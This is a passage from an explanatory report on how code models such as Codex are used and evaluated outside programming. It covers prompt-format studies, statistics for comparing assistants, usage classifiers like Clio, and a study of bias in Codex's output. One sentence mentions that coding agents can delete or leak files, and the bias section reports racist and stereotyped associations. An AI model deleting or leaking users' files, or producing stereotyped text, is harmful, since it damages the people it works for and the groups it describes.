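Format matters even in programming. In an example from *Piloting Copilot, Codex, and StarCoder2* (2022), Copilot was asked to return the largest even number between two given numbers and returned the smallest. Small changes in a prompt's wording that kept its meaning could decide whether Copilot's answer was right. Someone who tries only one wording can't tell whether a wrong answer is due to the model's limits or to the wording.

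### Plans and stories written as Python

*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) also tested Codex on ordinary-language tasks, more systematically, using tasks whose answer is a graph, meaning a set of items with links between them. In one task, the model gets a goal, such as serving pot pies on a plate, and has to work out which steps depend on which. Someone can let the pies cool and open the cupboard in either order, but can't serve the pies before taking out the plates. Another task is to track where water, light and carbon dioxide are at each stage of a text about photosynthesis. A third is to build a graph of an argument for or against a belief, such as that factory farming should not be banned.

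Long lists of links are rare in ordinary text, so language models tend to write them badly. The researchers therefore rewrote the graphs as Python. Each step in a plan became an object, and each link became a line of code attaching one step to another. The prompt contained between 3 and 30 finished examples and the start of a new program. Codex completed the program, and the researchers converted it back into a graph.

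They used code-davinci-002 as their Codex model. The baselines included text-davinci-002, given the same examples, and T5, a smaller language model that they or earlier researchers had fine-tuned on the task. F1 in the table combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that it finds.

| Task | Codex with Python | text-davinci-002 | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
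| Linking the steps of a plan (F1) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 51.9 after 100 examples, 75.7 after about 4,000 |
| Tracking things through a process (F1) | 63.0 | 58.0 | |
| Argument graphs with a valid structure | 45.2% | 23.6% | 38.2% after 1,500 examples, 43.2% after 2,500 |

Codex did less well when it had to write a whole plan itself. Its wording was closer to the human-written plans than text-davinci-002's was, but it produced a graph of the right shape less often, 53% of the time against 64%. This is some evidence against the idea that training on code mainly helps a model with structure.

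Madaan and colleagues also swapped the prompts to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the format. On linking steps, text-davinci-002 scored 43.1 with a text prompt and 49.3 with a Python prompt, while Codex scored 44.5 and 56.5. Starting from text-davinci-002 with text, changing only the model added 1.4 points, changing only the prompt added 6.2, and changing both added 13.4. An evaluator who had tried Codex only with ordinary text would have found almost no advantage. The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain because the paper's figures for text-davinci-002 vary between comparisons. On argument graphs, for example, that model scored 23.6% in one comparison and 33.2% in another.

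In *The Magic of IF*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023) tested how well code models reason about causes. Programs state conditions explicitly, with words such as "if", while stories usually leave the reader to infer them, so a model trained on code might have learned more about cause and effect. In the first task, the model reads the beginning and end of a story and supplies what happened in between. Given a story that begins with a family holiday and ends with a boy running happily to a new toy, Codex suggested that somebody had given him the toy. In the second task, one event in a story is changed, and the model must revise the ending to fit, changing as little as possible. In one story, Janice takes cupcakes to work, and her colleagues love them. If the frosting had been a disaster, they would have hated the cupcakes and Janice would have gone home embarrassed.

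The prompt presented the events as functions in a Python program, joined by "if", and contained no solved examples. On a measure of word overlap with human-written answers, Codex scored 39.6 on the first task, against 27.0 for text-davinci-002 and 25.8 for text-davinci-003. On the second, it scored 70.0, against 54.7 and 45.2. People who compared 100 pairs of answers to the first task found Codex's more coherent overall in 40% of judgements and text-davinci-002's in 22%, with no preference in the rest.

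The human judgements are better evidence than word overlap, which favours answers as short as the reference. On a sample of 100 stories, GPT-4 scored only 29.2 for word overlap on the first task, while Codex scored 39.8. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to GPT-4's more detailed answers.

They also altered the program to see what mattered. When they replaced the functions' names with meaningless ones, Codex still scored 39.1 on the first task. When they also scrambled the functions' places in the "if" statement, the score fell to 30.3. With the original program translated into Java, Codex scored 42.0. The prompt's logical structure thus mattered much more than the programming language. Codex still scored 37.5 with a plain text prompt, so most of its lead over text-davinci-002 didn't come from the code format.

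It is less clear that the lead came from training on code. Both studies treat text-davinci-002 as a text model, but Liu and colleagues also say that it and text-davinci-003 "originate from" Codex, and this matches OpenAI's old index. If so, the studies compared Codex with instruction-tuned models built from it, and all of them had trained on code. Liu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning weakened the later models' causal reasoning. A clean test would need two models that differed only in whether they had trained on code, and these studies had no such pair.

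### Medical exams and BIG-Bench Hard

Medical exams depend more on knowledge that a collection of code is unlikely to supply. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) tested the Codex model code-davinci-002 on two sets of medical exam questions and a third set about the findings in research abstracts. Each prompt included five example questions with reasoned answers. The model answered each new question 100 times, and the researchers took the most frequent answer.

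| Questions | Codex | Human pass mark | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing exam | 60.2% | 60.0% | 87.0% |
| Medical entrance exams | 62.7% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| Research abstracts | 78.2% | | 78.0% |

This is a remarkable result for a model that OpenAI offered for programming, but the first pass was by only about three questions out of about 1,300. Chance alone could easily move a score on that many questions by two percentage points either way.

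On the medical licensing questions, without any worked examples, Codex scored 52.9% and text-davinci-002 scored 47.1%. Codex evidently kept a lot of medical knowledge despite its training on code. A model didn't need to specialize in code to do well, since Llama-2 70B, a general model, later reached 62.5% with five examples and 50 generated answers per question.

Results depended heavily on the prompt. Without examples in the prompt, Codex did poorly when asked to reason step by step. Asking text-davinci-002 to reason sometimes produced worse results than asking it directly for the answer. On the research abstracts, it scored 73.2% with a direct question and averaged 59.9% across five versions of "think step by step". With either kind of prompt, text-davinci-002 also chose option D too often, so evaluators using multiple-choice questions should shuffle the options.

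A doctor on the team read 50 of text-davinci-002's explanations. Of the 16 that led to a correct answer, four still showed wrong or insufficient knowledge. Scoring only the final answers would miss this, and such an explanation could mislead a user even when the answer is right.

BIG-Bench Hard (Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) covers a wider range, with 23 tasks on which earlier language models had failed to beat the average human rater. Some are close to programming, such as evaluating a chain of "not", "and" and "or", while others depend more on language, such as working out a date from a description. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues replotted the original results in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) and found that Codex, when prompted with worked reasoning, scored higher on average than both InstructGPT and PaLM 540B, a much larger Google model.

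Schaeffer and colleagues found that large gains on the algorithmic tasks had pushed up Codex's average. On the language tasks, writing out its reasoning brought Codex only mediocre gains and sometimes made it worse. The average is therefore not good evidence that code models reason better in general, and it would be of little use to someone choosing an assistant for office correspondence.

The same researchers replaced the worked reasoning with nonsense that still ended in the correct answer. One example read, "If tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018." Codex did nearly as well with the nonsense as with valid reasoning, and better than with no reasoning. They tested only Codex, but the result fits the view that examples in a prompt mainly show the model what kind of text should come next. So a good score with a reasoning prompt doesn't show that the model followed the reasoning.

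### Whether code-shaped prompts help

Madaan's and Liu's results might suggest that one should always address a code model in code. Zhang, Dugan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Curious Case of Code Prompts*, tested this on 12 tasks, mostly with 1,000 examples each. They wrote every task both as ordinary text and as Python variables with explanatory comments. These are some of the results for code-davinci-002:

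| Task | Text prompt | Code prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Putting two steps of a how-to article in order | 62.2% | 72.7% |
| Working out whom or what a pronoun refers to | 60.7% | 71.6% |
| Matching a step to a goal | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| Answering questions about a passage (F1) | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| Summarising news in a short paragraph (overlap) | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Summarising news in one or two sentences (overlap) | 14.5 | 11.0 |

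Code prompts did better on only three of the 12 tasks, and on one of those the gain was less than a percentage point. The result was hard to predict from the type of task. Ordering steps and matching a step to a goal both draw on common sense and use the same how-to articles, yet the code prompt improved results on one and worsened them on the other. On some tasks, the best of four code styles scored nearly 14 points higher than the worst.

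The news summaries also allow a direct comparison of models on a common off-label task. With text prompts, the code model scored higher than the older general model, davinci (the original GPT-3), on both longer summaries (11.7 versus 9.3) and shorter ones (14.5 versus 9.4). The code model's instruction-tuned descendant, text-davinci-002, scored 13.6 on the longer summaries and the same 14.5 on the shorter ones. The scores count two-word sequences shared with a reference summary, which is a poor check on whether a summary is true. The code model was also newer than davinci, so its higher scores don't show that learning to program improved its summaries.

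Zhang, Dugan and colleagues repeated the text prompts five times with different examples and got nearly the same scores each time. But on matching steps to goals, all five runs scored about 51%, while the main comparison gives 92.4%. Repeating a test measures how much luck affects the result, but it can't show that two set-ups differ or which of them is wrong.

Other researchers have had more success with code prompts. In *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (2024), code prompts beat text prompts in 11 of 15 comparisons on questions whose answers depend on conditions. The advantage was smaller on the dataset where language mattered most. *Code4Struct* (2022) used code prompts to extract events and the people and things involved. With five or more examples, code prompts helped every model except text-davinci-003 on one measure, but most models showed no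 clear trend on another.

Results with newer models are still mixed. *Steering Large Language Models between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (2024) compared seven ways of using code or text on 14 tasks, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview. None was always best, and on a task about dates, using code made the reasoning worse. It seems sensible to try a prompt written like code when the answer has a definite structure or follows from explicit conditions, and to expect little from it for prose, but an evaluator still has to test both code and text prompts.

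### A code model with a Python interpreter

Current coding agents can run the code they write, which none of the Codex tests above allowed. In *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) gave four models a Python interpreter and up to ten turns to write, run and revise programs. Three were general models, and the fourth was Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, a code model. The eight tasks included following detailed writing instructions, reading comprehension and correcting typing errors, as well as mathematics and logic.

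The researchers also let each model produce its own examples from five practice problems per task. The model attempted each problem six times. The researchers then put the better half of its attempts into the prompt, one at a time, and measured how much each helped with the other four problems. The two most helpful became the examples for the real test. This took 90 runs per task and no fine-tuning.

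These scores are for the code model on the five tasks outside mathematics and logic. The researchers paired the code model with QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, meaning one with extra training in working through problems at length.

| Task | Without Python | With Python | With Python and examples | QwQ 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 34.8 | 30.6 | 38.6 | 39.3 |
| Writing text under strict constraints | 16.4 | 25.1 | 38.5 | 20.0 |
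| Reading comprehension | 54.2 | 47.0 | 57.2 | 55.5 |
| Listing words with very different meanings | 74.2 | 74.0 | 84.1 | 73.6 |
| Correcting typing errors | 31.1 | 22.2 | 60.9 | 56.9 |

An evaluator who had only switched on the interpreter would have concluded that running code harms this model's reading and proofreading. With two examples in the prompt, the same model did about as well as or better than the reasoning model on all five tasks. Some of the differences are too small to mean much, especially in reading comprehension, which had only 59 problems. The gain in proofreading is harder to dismiss, though that test had only 45 problems.

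The Python interpreter accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave two of the general models examples but no interpreter, the average over all eight tasks rose by about six points. Adding the interpreter raised it by roughly another 15 to 20. In proofreading, however, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 82.2% with examples alone and 72.4% with both, and it rarely wrote code for the reading task. Zhang, Colas and colleagues have good evidence that a code-running harness can help outside programming, but for tasks that consist mostly of language, a couple of well-chosen examples may help as much or more. The models are older than those in the agents of late 2026, so the scores will be out of date.

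### What successes and failures prove

A short run of successes can make an unreliable assistant look dependable. An assistant that fails a quarter of its tasks still has about a 6% chance of getting ten right in a row.

Comparing two assistants takes more runs than most people expect. Suppose one writes an acceptable summary 60% of the time and the other 80%, so that the first fails twice as often. With one run each, the weaker assistant does at least as well as the stronger one 68% of the time. The following table gives approximate figures for longer tests, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance:

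| Runs of each assistant | Chance that the weaker does at least as well | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 16% |
| 20 | 11% | 28% |
| 40 | 3% | 50% |
| 80 | 0.3% | 79% |

The standard formula for the number of runs gives nearly the same answer:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The middle bracket measures how much results vary from run to run. So it takes about 80 runs of each assistant to tell a 60% rate from an 80% rate, and about 290 of each to tell 70% from 80%. Checking a single assistant against a fixed standard of 60% takes only about 40 runs if its true rate is 80%.

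These figures assume that the runs are independent. Eighty summaries of the same minutes measure only how well the assistant handles those minutes, so the evaluator should use many different sets of minutes. If the software always picks the most likely token, repeating a prompt may just produce the same answer again.

Failures are easy to misread too. Smitop showed Codex a small code change that marked a programming feature as outdated, and asked for a commit message. Codex wrote about an unrelated code formatter. When Smitop asked it to first explain what the change did, Codex gave a relevant explanation and then a good message. Someone who stopped after the first prompt would have wrongly concluded that Codex couldn't do the task.

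The second prompt was only partly successful. The explanation named a future version in which the feature would disappear, although nothing in the change mentioned one. Smitop had also adjusted a setting that discourages repetition, so the new wording may not fully explain the improvement. Codex had some ability to write commit messages, but Smitop never found a prompt that produced good ones consistently.

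A prompt can fail because the model lacks the ability, but also because the wording was poor, a filter blocked the reply, the assistant had standing instructions to decline, or it lacked a tool it needed. An evaluator can rule out some of these causes by running the same model in another harness. If the model still fails, the strength of the evidence that it lacks the ability depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for a prompt that works. Zhang, Dugan and colleagues admit that better prompts than theirs very likely exist for every one of their tasks.

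Trying more prompts also increases the risk of overestimating the assistant. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts ten times each, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60%. There is a 61% chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times. Reporting that prompt's score would make the assistant look far better than it is, so the evaluator should test the prompt again on new material.

Even an honestly reported best score may be irrelevant to ordinary users. Liévin and colleagues got Codex to pass the licensing exam by giving it five worked examples and having it generate 100 answers to every question, and hardly anyone uses a product that way. An evaluator checking whether a dangerous ability exists needs the best score a thorough search can reach, but one deciding whether office staff can rely on the assistant needs the score for the prompts those staff type.

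## Finding out what people use it for

To test realistic prompts, an evaluator first has to find out what people type. Posts like Ido's can't show how common a use is. The company that runs a coding assistant has better evidence because users' requests pass through its servers, but its staff can't read millions of private messages. It can instead use a usage classifier, a model that sorts requests into categories.

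### From records to categories

Suppose the company wants to know how often people use its assistant to draft letters. It takes a random sample of sessions, and the classifier labels each one by purpose. Researchers check some of the labels against a source they trust more, such as labels that people assigned by hand. They then publish only totals, leaving out any group so small that a reader might recognise someone in it.

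The categories can come from a fixed list or from the requests themselves. A fixed list makes it easy to compare one month with the next, but it may have no place for a use that its author didn't think of, and off-label uses are often of that kind. Clio, a system Anthropic built to study the use of its Claude models, takes its categories from the requests. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the steps:

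1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for, while leaving out private details. An ordinary program records simple facts such as the number of messages.
2. Another model turns each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. It places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
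4. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
5. A model arranges the groups, often thousands of them, under broader headings that analysts can browse.

In one conversation from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, someone asked for a caption for a video about marketing a small business. Clio put the request in a group for social media captions, which it placed under social media content and then digital marketing. Nobody had to define a category for captions beforehand. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

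Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on a million conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's general chatbot. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at just over 10%. In smaller groups of conversations, people interpreted dreams, modelled traffic and had Claude run tabletop role-playing games.

The researchers checked the categories by generating 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for guessing. But artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may miss sarcasm or slang in real conversations, and that the grouping works less well for conversations that fit several categories.

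Clio protects privacy at four points. The model leaves private details out of the summaries and the group descriptions. The system drops any group with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups when they audited a run on 5,000 conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) disputes that such layered protections are enough.

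Dropping small groups also hides unusual uses, which may be the ones an evaluator is looking for. Anthropic therefore skips the minimum group sizes and the final check when it uses Clio to investigate abuse, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results to accounts. Outside readers of the published totals can't do this.

### Who uses Codex, and for what

OpenAI used fixed lists to study Codex, which by then was its coding agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared individuals on personal plans, people with business or enterprise accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI's workers had no usage limits and plenty of training, so their habits may show where use is heading but are a poor guide to how people use Codex in an ordinary office.

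The researchers first sorted users into three personas. A classifier labelled each request as typical of a developer, a general knowledge worker (such as someone who writes memos or analyses spreadsheets) or a personal user. Each user got the label most common among their requests over 30 days, with the most recent request breaking a tie.

Johnston and colleagues checked the labels against the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier labelled over 90% of the engineers as developers and over 90% of the sales staff as general knowledge workers. This is encouraging, but engineers and salespeople are easy to tell apart. A data analyst or a scientist who writes programs would be a harder test.

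A persona describes what someone mostly does with Codex, which may differ from their job. A lawyer who uses it mainly to write scripts counts as a developer. A programmer who sends 60 requests about code and 40 about letters also counts as a developer, so a count of personas leaves out the letters.

The researchers therefore also classified each request by task, according to the result the user wanted rather than the tools the agent used. If someone asks for an expense claim and Codex writes a program to produce it, the task is accounting. The list has ten main categories, each with narrower ones inside it:

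| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Code understanding | Questions about a program, planning a change |
| Code implementation | New features, prototypes, games, bug fixes |
| Code validation | Tests, security reviews |
| Engineering operations | Managing versions of code, setting up computers, investigating faults |
| Application management | Configuring Codex, entering data, operating websites |
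| Data analysis | Cleaning, labelling and interpreting data |
| Research | Web searches, company documents, market research |
| Knowledge artifacts | Documents, slides, spreadsheets, images, PDFs |
| Collaboration | Drafting messages, scheduling, meeting notes |
| Business function workflows | Invoices, recruitment, customer support, contract review |

Some of these categories mix programming-related tasks with unrelated ones. "Knowledge artifacts" includes both software manuals and memos, and "application management" includes both configuring Codex and filling in web forms. Casual conversation has no category of its own and presumably falls under "other". The researchers left "other" out when they calculated the shares, so their figures are little help in estimating how often people simply chat with Codex.

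Software work was still the most common use in all three populations. The first five categories in the table made up a large share of the average user's requests, although OpenAI's workers did more research and business tasks than outside organisations. The paper's detailed persona figures add up to about 59% developers among individual users and 67% among organisational ones.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations between August 2025 and early June 2026. The number rose 12-fold at OpenAI itself, where more people were already using it.

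The outside figures started from almost nothing. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* reports that Codex's share of organisations' active users rose from just above 0% in August 2025 to about 17% by June 2026. Among individuals who had recently used either ChatGPT or Codex, its share was still under 1%. A group that starts as one user in 10,000 is still less than 2% of users after 189-fold growth.

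The way the researchers assigned personas may also exaggerate the growth. They based the labels on requests from the 30 days before June 11, 2026, so someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon gave it up may have no label and be missing from the starting count.

OpenAI also released desktop apps, opened Codex to free accounts and added features for knowledge work during this period. Part of the growth therefore came from OpenAI widening Codex's audience and purpose, and some of the new use may no longer be off-label.

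### Turns that use no tools

Johnston and colleagues found that 60.3% of Codex turns in the week before June 11, 2026 called at least one external tool. A turn is a user's message and everything the agent does in response. For ChatGPT, 21.9% of turns included a tool call.

The two-fifths of Codex use that looks like conversation is not necessarily off-label, because programmers often have good reason to ask something that needs no tool. The agent may have read the relevant file in an earlier turn, so it can explain an error or compare two designs from what is already in the prompt. Someone may also paste in a function and ask what it does. Calling a tool for each of these ordinary programming questions would only make the harness slower.

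Off-label work often needs many tools. The expense claim made from forty receipts took several. Sorting sessions by their number of tool calls would group that one with programming, and would group a question about an error message with chat. Johnston and colleagues call tool use an imperfect measure of how far an agent acts on its own, and it is a worse measure of what the user wanted.

### Knowledge workers on Codex and Cowork

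In early June 2026, OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20% were knowledge workers (roughly a million people), and more than 5% were personal users (at least 250,000). Developers were still the largest group, according to OpenAI's announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026).

These shares don't quite match the study by Johnston and colleagues later the same month. Adding up its detailed figures puts knowledge workers at about 30% of individual users and 26% of organisational ones, and no mixture of the two groups gives the earlier figure of 20%. The time window may explain part of the gap. The earlier figure covers weekly users, and if office workers open Codex less often than programmers do, a longer window will include more of them.

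OpenAI also counted how many of the knowledge workers did each kind of task in a week. Some 72% produced documents, images or other artifacts, 47% did engineering operations, 46% wrote code and 41% did research. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one person can do several kinds of task. Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* mistakenly presents most of these percentages as shares of weekly use.

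A group's share of users can differ widely from its share of requests. Suppose nine programmers each send 100 requests a week, and one office worker sends 20, all for help writing letters. The office worker is 10% of the users but sends about 2% of the requests. More than a quarter of Codex requests in India had nothing to do with coding, according to company figures in *OpenAI Codex usage in India surges 27-fold since start of 2026* (The New Indian Express, 2026). That figure counts requests, so it can't show whether Indian office workers use Codex more than office workers elsewhere.

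Data analysis was OpenAI's fastest-growing task among knowledge workers, at 110% week over week. At that rate, use would multiply by more than 19 in four weeks. Such growth can hardly continue for long, and it suggests another small starting number.

Anthropic has published a similar breakdown for Cowork, which it launched in January 2026 to bring the abilities of its coding agent, Claude Code, to office work. For Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026), the company classified 1.2 million sessions from May 11 to 31, 2026, into 20 categories. These were the largest:

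| Work | Share of sampled sessions |
|---|---|
| Business process and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running software and its infrastructure | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
| Data analysis and business intelligence | 5.8% |
| Document processing and extraction | 4.1% |
| Sales and revenue operations | 4.0% |

Anthropic offers Cowork for office work, so the business tasks are its intended use. The software work, at nearly 16%, is the most likely candidate for off-label use. Two products built on much the same technology can therefore have opposite off-label uses, and an evaluator can't apply one product's usage figures to the other.

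Business operations is the largest category, with a third of sessions. Anthropic thinks one reason is probably that finance, marketing and human resources have no categories of their own. Splitting business operations in three would change the ranking even if usage stayed the same.

Anthropic collected no more than a fixed number of sessions per hour, which gives busy hours too little weight. Suppose a product has 10,000 sessions in a busy hour, 2% of them personal, and 2,000 in a quiet hour, 10% of them personal. A sample of 1,000 from each hour gives a personal share of 6%, but the true share is 400 out of 12,000, or 3.3%. A company that knows its hourly totals can correct this by giving each busy-hour session five times the weight of a quiet-hour session.

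Anthropic chose its dates because the shares had shifted around May 11, apparently after a change in its labelling system. A reader who compared April with June might have mistaken the shift for a change in users' behaviour. The best way to avoid this mistake is to run the old and new classifiers on the same sessions whenever the system changes.

### Companies measuring themselves

Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure in the June study comes from OpenAI. Two of the study's academic authors worked on it as paid contractors, and the company had an interest in showing that its agent was spreading beyond programmers. Anthropic has the same interest in Cowork. The counts may still be right, and both companies disclosed weaknesses in their methods. But outsiders can't rerun the classifiers on the same records, and the companies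 choose which comparisons to publish.

Public data on usage are scarce, and the datasets cover different people. Tamkin and colleagues looked at two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding was common in both, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more attempts to test the models' limits. For coding agents, Johnston and colleagues mention SWE-chat, a set of real sessions from open-source developers. Because it was designed around developers, it is of little use for estimating how many people in other jobs, such as accounting, use an agent.

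Anthropic has since let outsiders choose the questions. Its *Enabling independent research*, from August 2026, describes a pilot in which three institutions ran their own studies through Clio, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, while METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Claude Code. Each had a sample of about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

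The pilot reduces the risk that a company asks only questions that will make it look good, but the researchers still depended on Anthropic's records and tools. As of early October 2026, it appears that neither company has published a newer breakdown of Codex or Cowork use and that no outsider has counted independently. An organisation that runs a coding assistant for its staff may learn more from a few thousand of its own sessions, if it can study them lawfully and with the staff's knowledge.

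### Rare uses and classifier mistakes

An organisation with its own records has to decide how many sessions to sample. Suppose 0.1% of sessions involve medical advice. The chance that a random sample of *n* sessions contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the share. Measuring how common the use is takes a far larger sample than finding it once:

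| True share of sessions | Sample for a 95% chance of one example | Sample to estimate the share to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 960,000 |

Finding no examples of a use in 3,000 sessions means only that its share is probably below 0.1%. In a company with a million sessions a month, that could still be several hundred conversations about medicine. If a privacy rule drops groups of fewer than 50 sessions, a larger sample is needed. A use with a 0.1% share would then need a sample of about 62,000 sessions for a 95% chance of appearing in the results.

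The calculation assumes that sessions are independent, and they often aren't. One person who asks about their medication every day could supply every medication question in the sample. The evaluator should count users as well as sessions, and perhaps take only one session from each user.

It also assumes that the classifier recognises the use. Suppose its sensitivity is 95%, meaning that it flags 95% of the sessions that really involve medical advice, and its specificity is also 95%, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 95% of the others. If the true share is 2%, then out of 10,000 sessions:

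- 200 involve medical advice, and the classifier flags 190 of them.
- 9,800 don't, and the classifier wrongly flags 490 of them.

The classifier flags 680 sessions, or 6.8%, which is more than three times the true share. Almost three-quarters of the flagged sessions have nothing to do with medicine. A bigger sample doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows with it.

If the evaluator knows the two error rates, the total is easy to correct:

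true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.018 / 0.90 = 0.02, or 2%. The formula subtracts the false alarms expected if nobody asked for medical advice, then scales up the rest to allow for missed cases. It corrects only the total and can't identify which sessions were wrongly flagged.

When a use is rare, a small error in the specificity changes the corrected share a lot. If the true specificity were 94%, the same reported 6.8% would mean a share of only 0.9%, and if it were 96%, the share would be 3.1%. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within one percentage point would require checking about 1,800 sessions that don't involve the use. For a use this rare, it may be simpler to have authorised staff read a random sample of the flagged sessions.

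Classifier errors matter much less for common uses. In Johnston and colleagues' figures, about 41% of individual Codex users are non-developers. If the classifier were right exactly 90% of the time for both developers and non-developers, the corrected share would be about 39%. Clio's 94% accuracy can't be used for this kind of correction, because it is an average over many categories and doesn't give the false-alarm rate for any one of them.

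The formula also assumes that error rates stay the same across sets of sessions, but classifiers tend to make mistakes on particular subjects. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with ratings from another model and found that the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs. They also flagged discussions of the fighting abilities of creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. An evaluator who measures a classifier's errors on programmers' sessions should measure them again before using it on a sales department's.

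### What the records leave out

Anyone can download StarCoder and run it on their own computer, and its developer, BigCode, receives no record of whether they use it for code or something else. The developer of such a model can count downloads, but can learn how people use it only from surveys, public projects and what people choose to report.

Other companies build products on a model through its API, the interface for developers. Anthropic's 2024 figures leave out these customers, as well as business accounts. Even where a provider is allowed to analyse this traffic, it sees requests assembled by the customer's software and may not know who typed the original words or why. A tutoring service built on a code model could look to the provider like thousands of requests to explain short programs. The customer knows more about its users, so anyone evaluating the product should ask the customer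 for records.

Records also show little about uses that people tried and gave up. Someone who asks a coding assistant to summarise a contract, gets a bad summary and never tries again leaves one session among thousands. A low share of sessions on contract work could therefore mean either that few people want help with it or that the assistant does it badly. Clio can count the messages in a conversation, but a short conversation may have ended because the answer was good. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can ask staff what they have stopped using the assistant for and try those tasks again.

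## What goes wrong outside programming

A user who gives up on an assistant's bad summary of a contract loses a few minutes. Other failures outside programming can do more damage. A model can produce racist or stereotyped text or answer in a character that nobody chose for it, and an agent can delete or leak files.

### Prejudice in comments and code

Chen and colleagues devoted an appendix of their 2021 Codex paper to bias. They tested research versions of the model without the output filters that a product might have, so Copilot's users may have seen less bias than the researchers did.

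The researchers first tested Codex on code. They gave it only the first line of a function, such as `def gender(x):`, and it had to infer from the name what the function should do. Its completions often treated gender as binary. After `def race(x):`, many of the most common completions sorted people into a few mutually exclusive groups. Most included "White", many listed only a few other groups before "other", and several used just "white", "black" or "none". In a few cases, when the researchers started with a function that classified people by age, Codex also suggested classifying them by emotion.

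An office worker might never see code like this. Suppose a personnel department asks a coding agent to chart the results of a staff survey, and the agent writes a program that sorts answers about ethnicity into three groups. The department gets a tidy chart, which doesn't show that the program put a fifth of the staff under "other".

The researchers had two competing hypotheses about prejudice in Codex's English. Long training on code might have made it less prejudiced than GPT-3's, because comments in program files are usually more neutral than text on the internet. But Codex might also rely on what it had learned as GPT-3 whenever it wrote English. To test these hypotheses, they prompted both models to describe people of particular genders, races and religions, and counted which words appeared near the name of each group.

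Codex's comments showed broadly the same biases as GPT-3's text, with less variety. Both models produced "terrorist" and "violent" more often when the prompt named Islam than when it named other groups. In the comments in Codex's training data, negative and profane words were not especially common near the names of groups, so Codex probably got these associations from GPT-3 rather than from programmers' comments. This is also some of the better evidence that Codex kept much of what GPT-3 had learned, even after training on code.

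Counting nearby words is a crude method, since "violent" counts the same in an accusation and in a denial. The prompts were also explicitly about groups, so the results don't measure how often such text would appear without such prompts. Chen and colleagues found that people could prompt Codex to write racist and denigratory comments, but they gave no rates.

Chen and colleagues tentatively concluded that Codex's text would do less harm than GPT-3's on average and about as much in the worst case. They expected less harm on average because people tended to give Codex precise and neutral prompts. That depended on people using it for programming, so the conclusion isn't very reassuring for other uses. Someone who asks a code model for a short story or an opinion on the news gives it the kind of open-ended prompt that GPT-3 got. Chen and colleagues also observed that Codex tended to act like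 GPT-3 when people had it write comments unlike those in its training data.

Five years of safety work separate Codex from current assistants, so these results are weak evidence of how often a 2026 product produces such text. The method is still useful. An evaluator can repeatedly give an assistant the same off-label task, such as writing a job reference, changing only the person's name or background, and then compare the results.

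### The poems of code-davinci-002

After instruction tuning, a model usually answers in the manner its developer chose. A base model, which has had no such training, has learned to continue texts by all sorts of people and has no fixed character, so the prompt determines who seems to be speaking. BigCode's sample dialogues made StarCoder answer like a polite technical assistant, and Ido got rude replies from Copilot by typing in capitals.

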